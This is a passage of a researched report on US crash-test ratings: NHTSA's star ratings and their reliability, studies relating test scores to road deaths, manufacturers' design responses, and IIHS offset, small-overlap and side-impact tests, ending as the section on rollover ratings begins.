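A car with a HIC of 550 and a chest reading of 40 g has a head risk of 4.4 per cent and a chest risk of 5.9 per cent. The combined risk, which is their sum minus their product, is 9.95 per cent, so the car gets five stars. If the HIC rises to 555, the combined risk becomes 10.02 per cent and the car gets four. GAO used this pair of readings to answer NHTSA's claim that stars avoided the false precision of the raw scores. A buyer would have seen two different ratings because of a five-point difference in HIC that means nothing in practice.

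The same formulas show where the legal limits fell on the scale:

| Readings at 35 mph | HIC | Chest | Combined risk | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in FMVSS 208 | 1,000 | 60 g | 34% | 3 |
| Average car, model years 1979–82 | 1,052 | 54.9 g | 33% | 3 |
| Average car, model years 1987–91 | 827 | 46.5 g | 19% | 4 |

A car that barely met the federal limits when tested at a higher speed than the law then required would therefore have earned three stars. The rating did not include the load on the upper legs, which the federal standard also limited.

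### Would a second crash give the same rating?

NHTSA normally crashed one car of each model. By 1995 it had checked only once how much the results varied between cars of the same model. In that check, three laboratories each crashed four Chevrolet Citations from a run of 12 built one after another. The 12 head scores averaged 685 but ranged from 495 to 954. If the chest reading had been 40 g in every test, the car with the lowest head score would have earned five stars and the one with the highest would have earned three.

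NHTSA attributed the variation to the test procedure, the laboratories, the instruments, the dummies and the cars themselves, but could not work out how much each contributed. GAO calculated from the same data that two head scores had to differ by about 219 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Volvo had done a similar experiment with seven cars of one model, the 760 GLE, and got scores from 697 to 1,004, which implies a threshold of 147 points. NHTSA changed its procedures after the Citation tests to make them more consistent, but it did not repeat the experiment to see whether the changes had worked.

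A second set of evidence arrived late. After reading a draft of GAO's report, NHTSA handed over results it had previously withheld as proprietary. Manufacturers had run their own tests of 119 models from model years 1991 to 1994, under essentially the same conditions as NCAP, and had given the agency the results before it crashed the same models itself. The two sets of injury risks had a correlation of 0.72. The star ratings compared as follows:

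| Seat | Same rating | One star apart | Two or more stars apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 65 (55%) | 45 (38%) | 9 (8%) |
| Front passenger | 53 (45%) | 57 (48%) | 9 (8%) |
| Both | 118 (50%) | 102 (43%) | 18 (8%) |

These shares come from the counts in the report's appendix. The report's summary says 32 per cent of the pairs differed by one star, which would leave about a tenth of the comparisons unaccounted for.

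When the two tests disagreed, the manufacturer's test gave the higher rating in 70 of 120 cases. Chance could explain an imbalance of that size, but so could manufacturers' choice of which results to submit. GAO could not tell how closely the companies had followed the government's procedure or whether they had unreported results, so these comparisons are a rough guide to how repeatable the ratings were. No model received one star in one test and five in the other, so the ratings could separate very good cars from very bad ones. A difference of one star was much less reliable. GAO estimated that a four-star car could have had a true injury risk anywhere from zero to 36 per cent, which extended into the two-star band.

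NHTSA agreed to update its information on reliability but objected to the word "unreliable", which it worried ordinary readers would take to mean that the tests had not made cars safer. GAO changed its report's subtitle in response. The two agencies were partly arguing about different questions. A noisy test can still lead a whole industry to improve, because a manufacturer must aim well above the threshold to be confident of a good score. But the noise matters a great deal to someone choosing between a four-star car and a five-star car.

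### Ratings and deaths on the road

Congress told NHTSA to find out whether its crash-test scores predicted real injuries and deaths. Comparing death rates by model is a poor way to check this, because different people drive different cars. Sporty models popular with young men have many fatal crashes even when the car protects its occupants well. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars then undergo essentially the same crash, and it hardly matters how carefully either person had been driving.

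He found 396 such collisions between cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars. According to the formulas, when a 50-year-old woman in a 2,500-pound car collides with a 20-year-old man in a 3,000-pound car, she is almost 11 times as likely to die as he is.

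The chest readings show how the comparison worked. In 125 of the collisions, one car had scored above 56 g in the NCAP test and the other had scored 56 g or less. In the worse-scoring cars 80 drivers died, against an expected 68.2. In the better-scoring cars 74 died, against an expected 77.6. Dividing each actual count by its expected count and comparing the two ratios gives a 19 per cent lower risk in the better-scoring cars. Kahane did the same for the other readings:

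| NCAP reading | Better-scoring car | Worse-scoring car | Collisions | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Up to 56 g | Over 56 g | 125 | 19% |
| Head | HIC up to 1,000 | HIC over 1,200 | 113 | 14% |
| Upper legs | Up to 1,600 lb on each, 2,600 lb in total | Over either figure | 132 | 20% |
| Weighted score from all readings | Up to 0.6 | Over 0.6 | 117 | 26% |

The 26 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kahane chose the weights that best fitted these particular collisions. He also picked 56 g because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size. The general result does not depend on these choices. Many other dividing lines gave significant differences, and the legal limit of 60 g, which nobody had chosen to fit the data, gave a reduction of 24 per cent in 92 collisions. The leg result is odd because people rarely die of leg injuries.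 Kahane could not fully explain it, but he noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading. If so, a low leg load was a sign of good design in general. The star formula, introduced a month before his study was published, did not include leg load.

GAO tried a different approach a year later. It first used detailed crash investigations, but so many were incomplete that it had usable records for only 46 drivers in single-car crashes and 131 in two-car crashes, and the results were inconclusive. It then divided cars from model years 1982 to 1991 into fifths by predicted injury risk and compared the number of belted drivers killed in frontal crashes per car on the road. The rates below are relative to the fifth with the lowest predicted risk, because the published rates per 100,000 vehicles are about a tenth of what the report's own totals of 1,036 deaths and 19 million vehicles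 give.

| Cars by NCAP result | Average predicted injury risk | Death rate (best fifth = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 9% | 100 |
| Second | 14% | 115 |
| Third | 19% | 114 |
| Fourth | 31% | 99 |
| Worst fifth | 72% | 128 |

Only the worst fifth had a death rate significantly different from the others. Its predicted injury risk was nearly eight times that of the best fifth, but its death rate was only 28 per cent higher. The fourth group, whose average risk would have earned three stars, had the lowest death rate. This method is weaker than Kahane's because the rates do not account for who was driving, which could hide real differences between the middle groups.

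The two studies' findings are more consistent than they first appear. Kahane chose his dividing lines so that roughly the worst 20 per cent of cars counted as poor and the rest as good or acceptable. Both studies therefore found that cars at the bottom of the NCAP rankings were more dangerous in frontal crashes. Neither gives much support for choosing a five-star car over a four-star one. Neither applies to side crashes or rollovers, and frontal collisions made up only slightly more than half of the accidents that injured people.

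### Nearly everyone gets four or five stars

The ratings became less informative as the cars improved. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) found that most vehicles were getting four or five stars, so buyers could see few differences between them and manufacturers had little reason to improve further. The remaining differences in stars also had the weakest evidence behind them, because the earlier research had not shown that the top groups differed in real crashes.

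GAO still judged the programme a success at encouraging safer designs, but described it as "at a crossroads". The legally required test in FMVSS 208 was about to move to 35 mph, the speed used for the ratings, which would remove the main difference between the two tests. The rating test also did not show what happens when a small car collides with a large pickup, because a car that hits a rigid barrier has to absorb only its own energy. Pickups and sport utility vehicles had become far more common since 1979. The European, Australian and Japanese programmes and IIHS took more into account. Their inspectors checked whether the passenger compartment had kept its shape and could adjust the score accordingly.

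NHTSA revised its ratings in the early 2010s. It added an overall score for each vehicle, put a dummy the size of a small woman in the front passenger seat, and began to count neck and leg readings. A rating programme can raise its requirements like this without banning any car from sale. But NHTSA took a long time to raise them. More than half of tested cars had been meeting the head, chest and leg limits at 35 mph since the second half of the 1980s.

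### What manufacturers changed

The average combined injury risk for drivers in the 35 mph test fell from 51 per cent in 1980 to 19 per cent in 1993. A few very bad results had raised the early averages, including a 1979 car's Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score of 4,513, which implies near-certain serious injury. The worst HIC score in 1993 was 1,459.

Air bags explain much of the later improvement. Between 1987 and 1993, cars with air bags had an average head injury risk of 6 per cent in the test, compared with 22 per cent for cars without them. By then the 1984 rule on automatic protection was taking effect. The improvement in the early 1980s is better evidence for the influence of ratings, because NCAP tested no car with an air bag before 1987. Average HIC fell from 1,052 for model years 1979–1982 to 915 for the next four, and average chest deceleration fell from 54.9 to 46.8 g.

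The timing fits a response to the ratings. NHTSA released the first results in 1979, so manufacturers had time to redesign their cars by model year 1983. Kahane describes how they could study the agency's films, see what the dummies hit, and test remedies in their own 35 mph crashes. Manufacturers made changes that no federal standard specifically required. Some reduced the amount of belt that unwound from the reel during a crash, which had let heads reach the steering wheel or instrument panel. Others kept the steering column from moving up towards the driver's head, stiffened the seat cushion, reduced how far the dashboard pushed into the cabin, or moved the seats to give people more room to slow down.

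But until October 1981, manufacturers also faced the 1977 passive-restraint rule, which would have applied the same injury limits at 30 mph. Engineers probably began developing the 1983 models while that rule was pending, and some of the redesign may have been preparation for it. Nobody can separate the effects of the ratings and the rule cleanly, because there was no comparable group of cars free from both.

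Kahane estimated that belted drivers' risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 20 to 25 per cent between model years 1979 and 1991. The largest drops came just after 1982, when test scores also improved most. He said his study could not determine how much of the decline NCAP had caused. GAO thought it reasonable to attribute some of the improvement to manufacturers' efforts to do well in the tests, but it could not estimate how much either.

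Manufacturers repeatedly told GAO that they had to design for the 35 mph test as if it were the legal standard, and a NHTSA official agreed that "in effect, it's a de facto standard". They had reason to do this even if few buyers paid attention to the scores, because a poor NCAP result risked bad publicity and typically led NHTSA to run a compliance test on the same model. A car that failed the compliance test could face a recall or a ban on sale, so the ratings' influence came partly from the mandatory standards.

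NHTSA ran the programme from an office called Market Incentives, on the official theory that informed buyers would reward safer cars. Neither GAO's 1995 analysis nor Kahane's collision study tested that theory against sales figures. They show that manufacturers improved their scores, but this could have happened because buyers cared a great deal about safety or only because executives wanted to avoid embarrassment. *The Car Book* and the magazine *Consumer Reports* reached more people with the results than NHTSA did, so the circulation of the agency's own publications is a poor measure of how many buyers saw the ratings.

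A car designed for a test may do better in the laboratory without protecting people any better on the road. The dummy in each front seat represented a man of average size, 5 feet 9 inches tall and about 167 pounds, and the car always hit a flat barrier squarely. A seat and belt that suited this dummy in this crash were not necessarily the best for a smaller driver or a glancing impact.

The choice of dummy is the clearest example of manufacturers trying to get a better score without changing the car. Until model year 1996, manufacturers could choose between an older dummy, the Hybrid II, and the more lifelike Hybrid III, which had a more flexible neck. In cars with air bags, head scores, where lower is better, averaged 511 with the Hybrid III and 695 with the Hybrid II. In cars without air bags, they averaged 1,141 with the Hybrid III and 903 with the Hybrid II. Manufacturers chose the Hybrid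 III for 24 of 51 cars with air bags but only 6 of 35 without. They argued that the head score was meant to predict skull fractures, so a high score was meaningless when the dummy's head had not hit anything. The cars tested with each dummy may also have differed. But GAO considered it fair to assume that companies picked the dummy they expected to give the better result.

The head-on collisions offer some reassurance on this point. Cars with better scores did better in real collisions, which happen at many speeds and angles and involve drivers of both sexes and all ages. For the cars of the 1980s, a good part of the improvement therefore carried over to the road. The evidence covers only passenger cars up to model year 1991, so it does not show whether further fine-tuning did any good once nearly all cars were scoring well.

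### Lives saved by ratings, standards and belt laws

NHTSA's most complete account of the benefits is Kahane's later review, which estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths to 879. Adding lap-and-shoulder belts, if everyone had worn them, would have reduced them to 510, and adding air bags would have reduced them to 381. The model works backwards from actual deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all three features, Kahane infers that another 619 survived because of them.

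These are hypothetical survivors whom nobody can identify. The total also assumes that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars. Kahane acknowledges that with far more deaths the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. The largest entries were:

| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
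| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 |
| Door locks, latches and hinges | 42,135 |
| Protection against interior impacts | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 |
| All others | about 52,000 |

The model includes "voluntary NCAP-related improvements" for belted people in passenger cars, such as the shorter belts and redesigned steering columns of the early 1980s. It includes none for light trucks and vans, because NHTSA's evaluations had not found that such changes saved lives in them. The agency also had not evaluated the effect of frontal ratings on cars with air bags. The summary table above does not list the NCAP-related changes separately, but the yearly totals put an upper limit on how many lives they saved. For people in cars, Kahane attributes 44,957 saved lives to voluntary improvements of all kinds and 340,451 to equipment that met a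 federal standard already in force. Only about 31,000 of the voluntary total falls in 1983 or later, when cars redesigned after the first ratings were on the road. If the NCAP-related changes count as voluntary, as their name implies, they saved at most that many people. The true figure must be lower, because the 31,000 also includes lives saved by better instrument panels and by equipment that manufacturers fitted ahead of a standard. Seat belts saved about 187,000 people in cars, six times this upper limit.

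The model separates voluntary improvements from federal standards by date, so the division shows little about what caused the improvements. The model counts a lap belt in a 1966 car as voluntary even if a state law required it, because no federal standard was yet in force. It attributes an energy-absorbing steering column in a 1969 car to the federal standard, although General Motors had put the same equipment in all its North American cars two years earlier. The tally does not estimate how many cars would have had the equipment without the standards, so the 340,451 lives are not an estimate of what the standards added.

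State belt laws produced the fastest gains, without any change to the cars. The number of lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as the laws got millions of people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years because of FMVSS 208.

The benefits of the early ratings depended on the same laws. The dummies in the 35 mph test always wore belts, and many of the changes manufacturers made in response helped only people wearing belts. In 1984, when the first redesigned cars had been on sale for about two years, only 14 per cent of drivers in NHTSA's city surveys wore belts.

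## Insurance-industry tests for offset and side impacts

NHTSA based its frontal ratings on one kind of crash, in which the full width of the car hit a flat wall at 35 mph. On the road, cars also hit each other off-centre, clip trees with one corner and run into each other's doors. IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, began publishing ratings for such crashes in 1995, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to do well in them. NHTSA considered making a high-speed offset test compulsory but dropped the idea in 2005. In 2007 it added a new side-impact test to the law.

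### Who pays for IIHS and what insurers gain

Three insurance associations, which represented 80 per cent of the US car insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959. At first it only supported other organisations' road safety work, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. According to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*, the board voted in 1968 to make it a research organisation. William Haddon arrived from the federal government to run it the next year. IIHS recalled on its 50th anniversary that insurers had asked for data on crashes and the cost of repairing damaged cars.

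Insurers pay for repairs and medical treatment, so they save money when crashes cause less damage and fewer injuries. IIHS's choice of tests reflects this interest. It started rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains and strains are the most frequently reported injuries in US car insurance claims. It also rates systems that prevent reversing crashes, which seldom hurt anyone but lead to many claims. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, founded in 1972, publishes insurance losses by make and model. Because insurers fund it, IIHS has little reason to flatter manufacturers, but it does have a reason to show that its ratings work.

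The first IIHS tests, in 1969, were of bumpers. In *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Kevin Frazier describes how IIHS put 1970 and 1971 models through the same low-speed crashes and found that the newer cars cost markedly more to repair on average. The IIHS president presented the results to a Senate subcommittee. IIHS credits its bumper tests with leading to the first federal bumper standard, which NHTSA issued in April 1971 under the 1966 Act.

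IIHS opened its own crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992. It buys cars from dealers so that manufacturers cannot supply specially prepared ones. A manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the vehicle. GAO found that IIHS chose models to cover a range of manufacturers and as much of the market as possible. IIHS rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Television programmes such as *Dateline NBC* have used the results.

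### The 1995 offset test

In an offset crash, only one side of the car's front hits the obstacle. IIHS has introduced two such tests, which differ from NHTSA's rating test as follows:

| | NHTSA frontal rating | IIHS moderate overlap | IIHS small overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1979 | 1995 | 2012 |
| Speed | 35 mph | 40 mph | 40 mph |
| Share of the front that hits the barrier | 100% | 40% | 25% |
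| Barrier | Rigid | Crushable aluminium honeycomb | Rigid |

IIHS's *About our tests* explains that in a full-width crash, the whole front structure absorbs the energy and the car stops very abruptly, which puts most of the strain on the belts and air bags. In an offset crash, a smaller part of the structure absorbs the energy, so the floor, pedals or instrument panel are more likely to push into the driver's space. A car can therefore do well in one test and badly in the other.

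NHTSA rated cars on dummy readings alone, whereas IIHS also measures how far the structure pushes into the passenger compartment and studies how the dummy moves. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummy's head, knees and lower legs, and the smears show what it hit. IIHS studies the movement because a near miss for an average-size dummy could be a serious injury for a taller or shorter driver. A NHTSA official told GAO that such observations add subjectivity and that other testers cannot repeat them, and many manufacturers agreed.

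At first, about half of the vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings, and more were rated poor than good. Ratings then rose quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that most models had been earning good ratings for more than a decade. Nearly all have earned them since model year 2013.

### The offset standard that NHTSA withdrew

The European Union made an offset test compulsory in December 1996, with a honeycomb barrier and a 40 per cent overlap, and Australia followed in 1998. The European test was run at 56 km/h (35 mph), so it involved about 23 per cent less energy than the IIHS test at 64 km/h (40 mph) ((56/64)² ≈ 0.77).

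Congress told NHTSA in 1996 to work towards an offset standard of its own. The agency ran more than 25 offset tests between 1998 and 2002, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2005). In December 2001 the White House office that reviews regulations asked NHTSA to consider giving the standard greater priority and improving its estimates of the benefits and any harm.

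The expected benefit was mainly fewer leg injuries. NHTSA estimated that about 85,000 front-seat occupants a year suffered moderate or worse hip or leg injuries in offset frontal crashes, and that a standard might prevent between 1,300 and 8,000 such injuries. A standard might also harm people in other cars. If manufacturers stiffened the front of a vehicle to protect its driver, the vehicle might do more damage to whatever it hit.

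To check this, NHTSA took six models whose IIHS ratings had improved after a redesign. It crashed the old and new versions of each into the front corner of a 1997 Honda Accord, in a test that simulated both vehicles moving at 35 mph. In five of the six pairs the redesigned version produced a higher head injury score in the Accord's driver dummy, and in four it produced higher chest acceleration. The effect was weaker among cars than among sport utility vehicles (SUVs).

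This evidence is thin. If the redesigns had made no difference, at least five of the six pairs would still have come out this way by chance about 11 per cent of the time (7/64). NHTSA crashed each version only once, although its own tests of identical Citations had shown how much head scores can vary. IIHS objected that some of the new versions were also heavier or taller, so the tests could not isolate the effect of stiffness. NHTSA accepted this but replied that the redesigned vehicles had been more dangerous to the Accord, whatever the reason.

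IIHS also presented crash records in which drivers of both vehicles died at higher rates when one vehicle had a poor rating than when it had a good one. That would suggest better offset ratings did not endanger other people. NHTSA answered that the analysis had not controlled for the weight, model or age of the opposing vehicles.

Another disagreement arose from the legal difference between a rating and a standard. IIHS wanted any federal test to take damage to the passenger compartment into account. NHTSA said it had not found a way to turn measurements of that damage into an objective requirement or to calculate how many injuries such a requirement would prevent. The 1966 Act's objectivity requirement applied to federal standards but not to IIHS ratings.

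Most manufacturers asked for more research, while an insurers' association, a safety group and IIHS wanted an immediate rule. NHTSA considered covering only passenger cars, which would have kept about 77 per cent of the benefit. In August 2005 it withdrew the proposal, saying it needed more tests, particularly of newer vehicles. FMVSS 208 already contained an offset test at up to 40 km/h (25 mph), but the IIHS test, at 64 km/h (40 mph), involved about two and a half times as much energy (64²/40² = 2.56).

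Manufacturers had meanwhile promised to reduce the mismatch between large and small vehicles. They said that by September 2009, the main energy-absorbing structures of all their light trucks would line up with the bumper zone of cars, or the trucks would have a second structure that did. These companies made over 99 per cent of the light vehicles sold in the United States and Canada. Some argued that NHTSA should wait for this work to mature. The agency did not accept that the work had to be finished first, but wanted to coordinate any offset standard with it.

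Anne Fleming, an IIHS spokeswoman, told Safety Research & Strategies (2005) that manufacturers were designing for the offset test anyway, so a standard would have added little burden but would have extended the improvements to every vehicle. Widespread voluntary compliance also left less for a standard to achieve. Even so, suppliers of breakaway pedals, which protect the driver's feet in a crash, said that many manufacturers used them in Europe and Australia but that they were uncommon in American cars. The suppliers had an interest in selling more of them. Europe and Australia also had offset ratings as well as laws, so the laws may not explain the whole difference.

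Frazier argues that federal regulators now issue rules only after market pressure has ensured that a safety measure will spread. The market responded to the offset test, but NHTSA still issued no rule.

### Small overlap and the untested side

Cars with good ratings in the 1995 test could still be weak at the front corners. The trade magazine Work Truck reported that, in a 2009 study of vehicles with good frontal ratings, IIHS found that small-overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats. Most of the structure that absorbs energy lies in the middle half of the front. When only the outer quarter hits a tree or pole, the force goes into the wheel and suspension and often drives the wheel back into the footwell.

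In 2012, IIHS introduced a test that reproduces this crash. Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, did well. Claims Journal (2012) listed the Acura TL and Volvo S60 as good and the Infiniti G as acceptable. Four cars were marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were poor. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

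All these tests struck the driver's side. Engineers at IIHS wondered whether the passenger's side had improved as well, and ran the same crash on the right side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, presented the experiment, and IIHS published the ratings that the vehicles would have earned:

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
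|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. Only these two vehicles looked structurally different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone. Some difference between the sides is natural because the steering column and pedal supports brace the driver's side, and the small gaps for the Tucson and CR-V could have been ordinary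 variation between tests.

IIHS had helped cause this. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The passenger seat is often empty, but more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

A further check suggests that the choice of test was responsible. IIHS ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both would have earned good ratings. Manufacturers sell many of the same designs in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there strike that side in moderate-overlap crashes. No other organisation ran a small-overlap test, so manufacturers had no comparable reason to strengthen both sides against it. Two vehicles are a very small sample, but the contrast is striking in the RAV4, whose right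 side did well in the moderate-overlap test and badly in the small-overlap test.

One possible remedy was to choose the tested side at random. IIHS did this in its roof-strength test, and the Cars.com journalist Kelsey Mays reported that it was considering something similar for small-overlap crashes. IIHS instead decided to rate the passenger's side separately from 2017, with a dummy in each front seat. None of the first group of midsize cars was rated marginal or poor for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), though IIHS still wanted their air bags and belts to protect heads better. Most vehicles now earn good ratings on both sides.

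### Side impacts: a standard, two ratings and a second standard

Side crashes account for about a quarter of deaths among people in US passenger vehicles. The side of a car has far less room to absorb energy than the front. The federal side-impact standard, FMVSS 214, at first led manufacturers to put beams inside the doors. In 1990 NHTSA added a test with a moving barrier that represents another car.

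The barrier moves at 27 degrees from a line perpendicular to the struck car, to simulate a collision at a junction where both cars are moving. In the compliance test it travels at 33.5 mph. NCAP adopted the same test for its side rating from model year 1997, but at 38.5 mph, which gives the barrier about 32 per cent more energy ((38.5/33.5)² ≈ 1.32). At that speed, the test represents one car travelling at about 34 mph (38.5 × cos 27°) hitting another that is crossing its path at about 17 mph (38.5 × sin 27°).

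NHTSA based its side-impact star rating on one number, the average of the dummy's lower-spine acceleration and its highest rib acceleration. A car earned five stars if this number corresponded to a 5 per cent or lower risk of serious chest injury. NHTSA also recorded head readings but left them out of the rating, and reported them separately only if they were dangerously high.

The rating also covered less of the car than the standard did, since NCAP tested only the driver's side and FMVSS 214 applied to both sides. A manufacturer might have earned more stars by strengthening the driver's side alone, but the passenger side still had to meet the standard.

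IIHS thought the federal barrier was out of date. NHTSA had developed it in the early 1980s, when most vehicles on the road were cars, and its front was too low to strike a dummy's head. In 2003 IIHS introduced a test with a taller barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup:

| | NCAP side test, 2005 | IIHS side test, 2003 | IIHS updated test, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier weight | 3,015 lb | 3,300 lb | 4,200 lb |
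| Speed | 38.5 mph | 31 mph | 37 mph |
| Shape of barrier | Car | SUV or pickup | Newer SUV |
| Dummies | Average-sized men | Small women | Small women |

The federal barrier carried about 41 per cent more energy than the original IIHS barrier, but according to IIHS it usually did less damage. It pushed against the strong lower part of the door frame, which the taller IIHS barrier missed. IIHS also chose a smaller dummy because women are more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and a shorter driver's head is more likely to hit the front of the other vehicle.

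Only about one in five vehicles earned a good rating in the first IIHS side tests, and nearly all the others were rated poor. Manufacturers then changed their designs. The Mitsubishi Lancer, for example, improved from poor for the 2005 model, which had no side air bags, to good for the 2008 model, which had them. Almost all current designs earn good ratings in the original test.

IIHS attributes these changes largely to its own programme, but manufacturers faced several other pressures in the same years:

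| Date | Step | Binding on manufacturers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | NHTSA adds the moving-barrier test to FMVSS 214 | Yes |
| Model year 1997 | NCAP starts rating side protection | No |
| 2003 | IIHS starts its side ratings | No |
| 2003 | Manufacturers make a voluntary commitment on head protection | No |
| By April 2005 | NHTSA proposes a side-impact test against a pole | Not yet |
| 2005 | Congress instructs NHTSA to improve side-impact protection | No, it binds the agency |
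| 2007 | NHTSA adds the pole test to FMVSS 214 | Yes, after a lead time |
| 2010 | NHTSA adds a pole test to NCAP | No |

In the proposed pole test, the car slides sideways at 20 mph into a rigid pole. A pole can strike the head directly, so the test required head protection that the moving-barrier test did not. GAO noted that manufacturers would have to meet head injury limits under the side-impact standard for the first time. NHTSA had proposed the main change before Congress acted later in 2005.

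The overlap makes it hard to estimate what share of new vehicles would have had side air bags without the rule. A manufacturer that installed them in 2006 may have wanted a good IIHS rating, but it had also promised better head protection and knew that a federal requirement was likely. The first IIHS results give a rough starting point, though they are based on models rather than sales and reflect the car's structure as well as its air bags.

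NHTSA's own side-impact ratings twice came after its side-impact standards. NCAP adopted the moving-barrier test after it had become law, and added a pole test three years after the 2007 rule. According to GAO, this order was the agency's usual policy, although no law required it. For head protection, the IIHS rating came before the federal requirement, and may have made the requirement easier to adopt by showing that manufacturers could meet it. But ratings did not start federal regulation of side impacts. FMVSS 214 included a crash test 13 years before IIHS introduced one.

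### Do good ratings mean fewer deaths?

IIHS has compared its ratings with deaths on the road. The figures below show how much lower a driver's risk of death was in a vehicle with a better rating than in a vehicle rated poor:

| Test | Crashes compared | Rating | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original moderate overlap | Head-on, with a similar vehicle | Good | 46% |
| Driver-side small overlap | All frontal crashes | Good | 12% |
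| Original side | Left-side crashes | Good | 70% |
| Original side | Left-side crashes | Acceptable | 64% |
| Original side | Left-side crashes | Marginal | 49% |

The moderate-overlap figure comes from 14 years of crash data and the side figures from ten. The small-overlap figure is lower, but it covers all frontal crashes, only some of which resemble the test. If about a quarter of the deaths occur in small-overlap crashes and the benefit is confined to these, a 12 per cent overall reduction implies that vehicles rated good cut the risk of death in such crashes by roughly half (12/25). This is only an approximation, because the one-quarter share comes from a study of serious injuries as well as deaths.

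In the side tests, the largest drop in risk is between vehicles rated poor and those rated marginal. Compared with a vehicle rated poor, the risk is 49% lower in one rated marginal, 64% lower in one rated acceptable and 70% lower in one rated good. Kahane's and GAO's studies of the early NCAP results also found the clearest differences at the bottom of the scale.

IIHS was assessing its own tests, and NHTSA had criticised an earlier assessment. In the offset debate, IIHS cited its finding that when a vehicle rated good and one rated poor collided head-on and someone died, the driver of the good vehicle was 74 per cent less likely to be the one killed. NHTSA replied that the study had not examined how ratings related to the age and weight of the vehicles or the age and sex of the drivers. The vehicles rated poor might have been older, for example. Awkwardly for IIHS, the study also found that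 cars rated good had higher death rates in frontal crashes than cars rated acceptable or marginal. The later figure of 46 per cent is much lower than 74 per cent, although it comes from a different comparison.

NHTSA had its own reasons to question the study, since it was defending its decision not to adopt the test. But the agency had produced little independent evidence by 2015. Kahane's review of safety technologies classed the IIHS offset tests as only partially evaluated and both the IIHS and the NCAP side tests as not evaluated. The side results are still hard to dismiss. A 70 per cent difference is large, and it probably arose because many of the vehicles rated poor had nothing to keep the driver's head from striking the door, the window or the other vehicle.

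### IIHS tests in 2026

IIHS replaces or retires tests once nearly every vehicle does well. IIHS (2025) lists the original side test, the head-restraint test and the roof-strength test as ending in 2022, and the original moderate-overlap test as ending in 2024. By the time the head-restraint test ended, a federal standard on the height and position of head restraints included requirements matching those IIHS used for its ratings. NHTSA also raises its requirements, but IIHS can do so without a federal rulemaking. IIHS has given an annual Top Safety Pick award since 2005 and can make a new test a condition of winning.

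In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) maintains three crash ratings: moderate overlap, small overlap and side. Since 2024 the small-overlap rating has combined the results for the driver's and passenger's sides. The current side test, introduced in 2021, delivers 82 per cent more energy than the original, because most fatal side crashes in vehicles with good ratings had been more severe than the old test. IIHS also rates seat belt reminders, the fittings for child seats, and systems that brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. It began rating headlights after finding that many lit the road poorly despite meeting the federal standard.

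For 27 years, the only dummy in the moderate-overlap test sat in the driver's seat. Manufacturers improved the belts and air bags in front but did not always make the same improvements in the back. So in 2022 IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child.

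## Rollover: ratings issued after a standard was dropped

NHTSA started rating rollover resistance after deciding against a binding standard for it. The agency first considered a minimum stability requirement in 1973, dropped the idea in 1994, and published its first rollover star ratings in January 2001.

In 1999 rollovers killed 10,142 people in cars and light trucks, a category that includes pickups, vans and SUVs, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2001). Of those who died in single-vehicle rollovers, 80 per cent were not wearing seat belts, and the crash threw 64 per cent partly or completely out of the vehicle. The chance that a single-vehicle crash would become a rollover varied by type of vehicle:

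| Type of vehicle | Share of single-vehicle crashes that became rollovers |
|---|---|
| Cars | 13% |
| Vans | 14% |
| Pickups | 24% |
| SUVs | 32% |

In about 95 per cent of rollovers, something trips the vehicle. Typically it runs off the road, slides sideways and hits a kerb, a ditch or soft soil. In the rest, steering and tyre grip alone tip it over.

### Petitions for a minimum standard

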